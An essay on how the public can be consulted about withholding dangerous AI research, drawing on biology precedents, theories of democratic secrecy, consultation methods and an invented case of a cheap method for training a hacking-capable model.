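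In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a much larger forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled its first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. All member states may take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups, so countries that cannot influence US policy can object to it there.

The Dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion, but no government has to follow the summary. The Dialogue also covers only civilian AI. Because hospitals and software companies use models such as Fable 5, governments could raise the loss of access to them, but they have no right to see the security evidence behind such a restriction. If the Dialogue affects a decision to withhold AI knowledge, it will probably do so by leading a government to change its own policy later, and that influence will be hard to trace.

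### Which consultations changed a decision

| Consultation | What changed | Evidence of influence | Who was missing | Restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Federal safety rules | Documented: the NIH adopted the statement the next day | The public | None classified |
| Cambridge | City law | Documented: the ordinance cites the board's report | People outside the city whom misuse could harm | None |
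| Bird flu papers | Both papers came out in full | Documented: the government accepted the advice | The public, and farmers in affected countries | Full papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing |
| Partnership on AI | Possibly its own advice to researchers | Inferred | Most people outside AI research | None, only invented cases |
| US open weights | Possibly the advice against immediate restriction | Inferred | People without the time or knowledge to comment | None |
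| EU code | The text of the code | Changes documented, but their causes mostly inferred | Civil society groups, from the developers' workshops | None in the public drafts |
| 2026 workshop | Nothing so far | None | Most of the world outside the United States | None |
| UN Dialogue | No binding decision, by design | Would have to be inferred | Anyone without a government or organisation to speak for them | None |

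The biology consultations had clearer effects than most of the AI ones, most likely because the research or its publication was already on hold. Scientists had paused their experiments before Asilomar, the Cambridge council had imposed a moratorium, and two journals were holding the flu papers. In each case, the people who wanted to go ahead needed an answer, so they had a reason to take the consultation seriously.

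The rules under discussion were going out of date before the consultation ended, because AI developers kept releasing open models in 2024 while the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) read the public comments. The agency noted that one of Meta's new small models beat a much larger predecessor on several tests, although it was too small to count as "dual-use" under the executive order's definition.

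The EU code had an effect without a pause because a law already required companies to comply in some way, and the code described how. A legal deadline can therefore have some of the same effect as a moratorium, with less disruption to research. Without either, a consultation may still produce good ideas, but decision-makers can easily ignore them.

Timing also limited what people could recommend. The Cambridge board could still ask whether the city should allow the research at all because the laboratory had not opened, while the NSABB could only choose who would read about experiments that were already complete. An AI company that wanted to give people the Cambridge board's range of choices would have to consult them before training a model, or at least before using it internally.

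Consulting the public did not reliably increase or reduce restrictions. Cambridge's residents allowed the research that many scientists feared they would ban. The experts on the NSABB first supported redaction and then openness. Neither result shows much about consultation in general, because people remember consultations that ended in a sensible compromise better than ones that collapsed.

Cambridge shows that people without scientific training can understand a technical risk if they have several months, evidence from both sides and the power to demand documents. The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists as different as George Wald, a prominent critic of the research, and Matthew Meselson praised the board's work. But the board's members read only public material, so outside scientists could correct their mistakes. The NSABB saw classified evidence, but its members were government-appointed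 experts. None of the eight consultations asked ordinary residents to judge a danger whose details they could not discuss publicly.

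## How people can be consulted about knowledge they may not see

The Cambridge review board could weigh the danger of recombinant DNA because none of its evidence was classified. Informed consent is harder for a hospital patient whom officials ask to accept secrecy about an AI attack method. She needs to know how much harm publishing the method could do and what she would lose if it stayed secret, such as an early warning. Both depend on how the method works, but each patient who is told could leak it, and telling every patient would end the secrecy.

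In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) traces the difficulty to the idea of agreement. Nobody really agrees to something if the other side has improperly withheld relevant facts, and the same seems true of citizens and their government. But disclosure can cut off the information that good decisions need. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and announcing this would have ended their access. Chinen concludes that democratic principles give only rough guidance on when to keep a secret.

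The patient can, however, judge the rules under which someone else withholds the method without having to judge the method itself. These rules include who decides, on what grounds and for how long.

### Public rules for secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (2004), an essay first published in 1999, gave the best-known version of this answer. Content may stay secret if the public has openly debated the rules for keeping it secret, a condition he called second-order publicity. In an earlier book, Thompson and Amy Gutmann set out what this requires. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), quotes their conditions, which come to four:

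- The policy is public, and only its details are secret.
- The public knows that the details are secret.
- Citizens can decide in advance whether the policy is justified.
- Citizens can review the details afterwards.

Anthropic met most of these conditions in April 2026, when it held back details of software flaws until they were repaired. But it chose the policy itself, so nobody outside the company could decide in advance whether it was justified. The US framework for reviewing models is worse because its rules are also secret. The US government has a long habit of this kind of secrecy. Thompson notes that until recently it had kept even its criteria for classifying documents secret.

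Thompson also said that citizens might well consent to some secret policies if they had the opportunity. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, reads this as an implicit appeal to hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent is a weak basis for secrecy by itself, because any official can say that the public would agree if it knew. Debating the rules for secrecy openly at least gives people a chance to refuse.

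Officials often appeal to necessity instead. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska argues that necessity cannot give a government the authority to keep secrets. If a rule allows secrecy only above a certain level of danger, officials facing a new threat below that level can argue that the level was set without this threat in mind and should be lowered. The British government could block disclosure in "exceptional circumstances", and the Information Commissioner observed that every important set of Cabinet minutes seemed likely to count as an exception. Mokrosinska suggests that the public might judge emergency secrecy afterwards, and perhaps excuse it without treating it as authorised. For AI, this supports writing down the threshold before a dangerous finding appears and requiring officials to defend any departure from it later.

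Thompson was writing about governments, and a company might reply that its research is private. In *Why states have no right to privacy, but may be entitled to secrecy*, Mokrosinska (2018) accepts that some groups can have a right to privacy but denies that governments can claim it against citizens, to whom they are accountable. People can demand oversight of a secret but not of private information, which is roughly information that is nobody else's business. A company's salary negotiations may be private, but a method that could shut down a hospital affects people outside the company, so it is better to treat it as a secret that needs public rules.

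### Kitcher on limits to research

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked an earlier question, whether a democracy should want certain research at all. In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he imagines a discovery that cooking the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would cause an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima. Even people who want science free of moral limits might agree that such research should stop, but they would add that such cases are very rare because people can rarely foresee what research will lead to.

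Kitcher's main argument for limits concerns a different harm, the harm done by research into whether some races or sexes are naturally less able than others. He argues that scientists ought not to do this research if the evidence is likely to be inconclusive but many people will read it as proof of inferiority, because it can then be expected to hurt people who are already worse off. He would give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt. He also opposes an official ban, because people would conclude that the government was hiding an unwelcome truth.

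The presumption in favour of inquiry applies fairly well to AI. The objection to bans applies only in part, since restricting an attack method can keep it from attackers even if the public becomes suspicious. But unexplained restrictions do make people suspicious, as Anthropic found when sceptics dismissed its warnings about Mythos as marketing.

To decide which research to pursue, Kitcher proposed an imaginary deliberation. *Science's Social Responsibility* (Jamieson, 2002), a review of the book, sets out the steps:

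1. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts, consider one another's needs and revise what they want.
2. They choose the problems that research should address and say how much each matters.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success.
4. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research programmes.
5. The deliberators vote on them.

Kitcher meant this as a middle way between rule by experts and "vulgar democracy", in which uninformed majorities decide. Jamieson points out that Kitcher says little about the moral limits on research, which is the part needed for restricting AI. But the steps can be adapted. Experts would estimate how many attackers could use a finding and how soon others would discover it, and the deliberators would say how much risk they would accept.

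Kitcher thought it enough for science policy to match what this deliberation would have produced, so nobody has to hold it. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, doubts that Kitcher's arguments justify measuring science against such an ideal. In practice, a laboratory can also always claim that an ideal public would have agreed with it, which is the same problem that Thompson's remark about consent raises.

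Kitcher's later book, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), comes closer to a real procedure. Scientists would take small citizen juries "behind the scenes" and teach them about the research. The jurors would report back to their communities and perhaps arbitrate some difficult questions. Reviewing the book, Richardson objects that democratic bodies need the power to decide important matters, not just inform the public. His objection is even stronger for restricted knowledge, because the jurors could tell their communities little of what they learned.

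### Can people judge rules without examples?

Public agreement to the rule "withhold research that would do more harm than good" means very little, because almost everybody would accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds the same problem in Immanuel Kant's test, under which a political action is wrong if its guiding principle could not be made public. A principle that includes the date of a police raid on the mafia fails the test, because announcing it would defeat the raid. The more general principle that the police may sometimes arrive unannounced passes easily, but so would many bad principles.

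A useful rule has to be specific enough for people to debate without helping an attacker. "Withhold a working attack on hospital software for up to 90 days while the maker repairs it" meets both conditions, because it states the harm, the reason and the limit, and an attacker learns nothing from it. Some details may still have to be left out. *Secret Law* (2018) treats secret legal rules as a grave threat to accountability but accepts that some are essentially harmless, and proposes judging each by its features. Under that approach, the exact score that triggers a review of an AI model could be secret if the public knew what the test measured and what happened to a model that failed.

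People also need examples to find out what they think. Someone may support a 90-day limit until she hears of a hospital that needs a year to replace its equipment. Such examples can come from old cases once the danger has passed, or from invented cases before then.

### Who checks that officials follow the rules?

Sagar's main objection to Gutmann and Thompson is that somebody has to judge how harmful disclosure would be, and the government usually does it. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Officials can also say that even giving their reasons would be dangerous, or give reasons so general that nobody can test them.

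His example is the US intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, had told Congress that disclosing a single total would start a debate about why it rose or fell, which would soon expose details of the agencies' work. When Sagar wrote in 2007, courts were still deferring to such claims. But Aftergood (2011) listed intelligence spending among the subjects with substantial breakthroughs in openness after decades of argument. The government has published the total for every year since 2007 while keeping the detailed breakdown classified. Colby's prediction seems to have been wrong, and people found that out only because the rule changed.

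Sagar argues that giving secrets to a committee does not fully solve the problem, because citizens then have to trust the committee. The majority on a secret committee can protect its own side because an honest member cannot warn the public, as a member of an open legislature could. A board that restricts AI knowledge could reduce this risk by publishing its vote count and letting dissenters publish an opinion without the dangerous details.

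An outside body with the power to order disclosure is a stronger check. In a case Mokrosinska describes, a Belgrade human rights group asked Serbia's intelligence agency for information about surveillance. The country's information commissioner ordered the agency to release it, and the agency refused. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this refusal violated the group's right to receive information. The commissioner had applied a public law to information the public had not seen, which is close to what Thompson's principle requires.

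Checking also gets harder as the number of secrets grows. Thompson reported that the US government created more than 3.5 million new secrets a year, and that about three million people in government and industry had authority to classify documents. Hathaway (2021) argues that overclassification is hard to fix partly because millions of people make split-second decisions about what to mark secret. Laboratories probably make far fewer serious decisions to withhold AI research, so a board could review each one, as long as the rules did not let every employee mark documents as dangerous.

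### Six ways to consult people

The simplest method is to ask for public comment on the criteria for restricting knowledge. In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of the rules for classifying documents, and an advisory board ran an online forum where anyone could comment on them. The new order, signed that December, forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and tells them not to classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. People could comment on such rules without seeing any secrets. But most commenters already follow the subject, and officials may ignore them.

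Citizens' panels can reach people who would never write to an agency. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, of 18 people each, spent five days weighing an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. They considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors to patients, shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in the medical cases but gave explanation at least as much weight in the other two, a difference that one general question about explanation would not have revealed.

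A panel on restricted AI knowledge could use substitute cases in the same way. The people writing the cases would change the technology but keep the features that matter, such as the number of possible attackers, the time a repair takes and the people who lose access. A secret method for attacking hospital networks might become an invented flaw in lifts. But whoever writes the cases can influence the panel's answer, for example by making every attacker incompetent. People who have seen real cases should therefore check that the substitutes resemble them, and supporters and opponents of restriction should each write some of the substitutes.

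Neither method helps when a decision depends on the secret itself. British courts have used special advocates for such cases since the late 1990s. These are lawyers with security clearance who represent people in closed hearings. Parliament introduced them for deportation cases after the European Court of Human Rights objected to the previous system. The advocate reads and challenges the secret evidence, but after reading it generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission. The person may know an innocent explanation that the advocate never thinks of. In 2009 the European court ruled that someone whose liberty is at stake must be told enough about the case against them to give the advocate useful instructions.

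In a decision about AI research, an advocate could speak for patients or for researchers who want a result published. These groups would have no alibi to give, so the ban on communication might do less damage than in court. But a large group cannot easily dismiss an advocate who represents it badly. Its members should at least tell the advocate their general priorities before the advocate sees any secrets.

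Affected people can also have seats on the body that grants access. In 2013 German researchers published the genome of HeLa cells, which doctors had grown from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her consent. Her descendants objected that the genome could reveal information about them. They and the US National Institutes of Health agreed to keep the data in a controlled database, and two family members joined the group that reviews researchers' applications. This worked partly because the affected family was known. Nobody knows in advance who will suffer from an attack on a hospital, so a representative has to speak for an ill-defined group and may still be outvoted.

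People need a way to appeal when a board refuses them access. Someone who asks a US agency to declassify a document and is turned down can eventually take the request to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members, senior officials from several agencies, read the document and can overrule the agency. The panel has released at least part of the disputed material in most of the cases it has decided, which suggests that agencies often keep more secret than they need to. However, it has had a large backlog, and all its members come from the government. Appeals over access to AI would have to be much faster, because a model may be out of date within a year.

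Expiry dates limit the damage from all these weaknesses. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that publishing a secret eventually stops being harmful, but the public always needs to be able to judge its rulers. Obama's 2009 order automatically declassifies most historically valuable US records after 25 years, although officials can exempt some of them. Sagar points out that a later government can also abuse its control over old secrets. He cites an order that President George W. Bush issued shortly before papers from the Reagan years were due for release, which let a sitting president withhold earlier presidents' papers. An expiry date is therefore much stronger if someone other than the secret's owner must decide whether to extend it.

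### An invented case

The following case combines the six methods. All its details and figures are invented.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a model with strong hacking ability for $400,000 instead of $40 million, which raises the number of groups that could afford one from about 20 to about 2,000. The laboratory and its main rivals have already signed an agreement to follow common disclosure rules. US courts would probably apply their test for prior restraints to a law forcing them to withhold a paper, while a contract is easier to defend.

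Three of the board's nine members are computer security specialists, and only they read the method. The other six are two people from services that attackers target, two researchers from universities or small developers, and two residents chosen by lot.

| When | Who takes part | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the discovery | The public, and a panel of 24 residents chosen by lot | Draft rules, and for the panel also three substitute cases | Anyone may comment. The panel sets the longest first restriction at one year, and the board must follow it |
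| Day 1 | The laboratory | Everything | It stops sharing the method and tells the board |
| Days 2 to 30 | The board and two cleared advocates, one for publication and one for people exposed to attack | The costs, likely attackers, repair times and chance of rediscovery. The specialists and advocates also see the method | The board needs six votes to withhold the method, and votes seven to two to do so for a year |
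| Months 2 to 12 | Software makers and hospitals, and anyone refused access | Flaws in their own systems, found by a model trained with the method | They make repairs. Three outside reviewers hear appeals within two weeks |
| Month 12 | The board, then the residents' panel | The board sees progress on repairs, and the panel sees the published record | The restriction ends unless seven members vote for six more months |

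On day 30 the board publishes a short notice that it has restricted a finding about AI training and cybersecurity. The notice cites the rule and gives the vote, the expiry date and the way to apply for access. It leaves out the laboratory's name, which could attract thieves, and the drop in cost, which would reveal to rivals that a much cheaper method exists. The two dissenters add a paragraph saying they think smaller defenders will fall behind.

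In month four, a university team asks to study the new model, and the laboratory refuses. The team appeals, and the reviewers give it monitored access to the model but not to the training method. In month ten, a second laboratory reports the same discovery. It has signed the same agreement, so it has to wait too. Without the agreement, it could have published alone, a risk known as the unilateralist's curse.

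By month twelve, software makers have repaired about 70% of the serious flaws. Four board members want to extend the restriction, but an extension needs seven. The board publishes the method, the drop in cost, its original estimates, the advocates' arguments, and the number of applicants it accepted and refused. Details of unrepaired flaws stay secret for another 90 days.

Some readers would think the board published too early, because a training method cannot be repaired like a software flaw and hundreds of new groups can now afford this one. The board's majority thought others would soon rediscover it anyway and that small defenders needed it too. After publication, outsiders can compare the board's estimates with what happened. The residents' panel also meets again to say whether its substitute cases were realistic, and if they were not, it can change the one-year limit.

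### Objections

**Consultation takes too long.** The invented case mostly avoids this problem, because the slow discussion takes place before the discovery and the laboratory stops sharing the method at once. To keep temporary secrecy from becoming permanent, the pause has to end after 30 days unless the board votes to extend it. If a danger spreads within hours, this would not help, and somebody would have to act first and face public judgement later, as Mokrosinska suggests.

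Organised interests may dominate a consultation. Large companies can send detailed comments and supply most of the experts. The coalition letter that ARI published about the US framework warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees. Publishing the rules and choosing some members by lot reduce this danger but do not remove it, because experts still explain the choices and somebody still writes the cases. Letting critics choose some of the experts would also help. Smith and colleagues point to the power to define terms such as "open" and "responsible", which can settle much of an argument before any panel meets.

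**Public consultation often gives people no power over the decision.** *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), which argues for giving everyone affected by AI a part in governing it, describes a Texas city council meeting where a speaker asked, at 11 o'clock at night in a nearly empty chamber, whether there would be a chance to weigh in. The mayor replied that she was doing so. "With any power?" she asked. Public comment alone gives people none. A panel whose decision binds the board gives them some, and so does a voting seat on the board, provided that the organisers settle what each group can decide before they know what it will say.

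**Showing the method to more people raises the risk of a leak.** Suppose each person who knows the method has an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year. If 30 laboratory employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Adding the three specialists and two advocates raises this to about 30%, while adding all nine board members, both advocates and all three appeal reviewers would raise it to about 36%. Most participants should therefore be told the likely effects but not the method. Real leaks are not independent, and a spy would choose the weakest target, but the calculation suggests that a small board adds less risk than the laboratory's own staff.

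**Most of the world has no say.** None of the six methods solves this problem well. A cleared advocate could speak for people in other countries, and the board could warn foreign hospitals about flaws in their systems. But governments are reluctant to give foreigners security clearance, and a panel of residents from one country has no right to accept a risk for people in another. An international board would be fairer, but each additional government would want its own people to see the secrets. The best available step may be to publish the rules and let other countries object, which they could at least do without seeing anything dangerous.

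**Catastrophic risk should not be put to a vote.** One reason is that most people cannot assess the technical facts. Separating the questions answers this fairly well, since the specialists estimate the danger and the other members help decide how much of it is acceptable. A more serious reason is that a majority could vote to benefit itself while exposing a minority to disaster. Jamieson noticed a similar gap in Kitcher's theory. Kitcher believed his ideal deliberation would not make the worst-off people even worse off, but Jamieson saw nothing in the procedure to prevent it.

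A law could set limits that no panel may relax, such as a ban on releasing working instructions for a pandemic pathogen. Legislators would still have to vote on that law, and somebody would have to decide which findings it covers. If the public has no vote on these questions, the risk remains, and a few executives and officials decide instead. They may be no more careful with other people's lives than the public would be.
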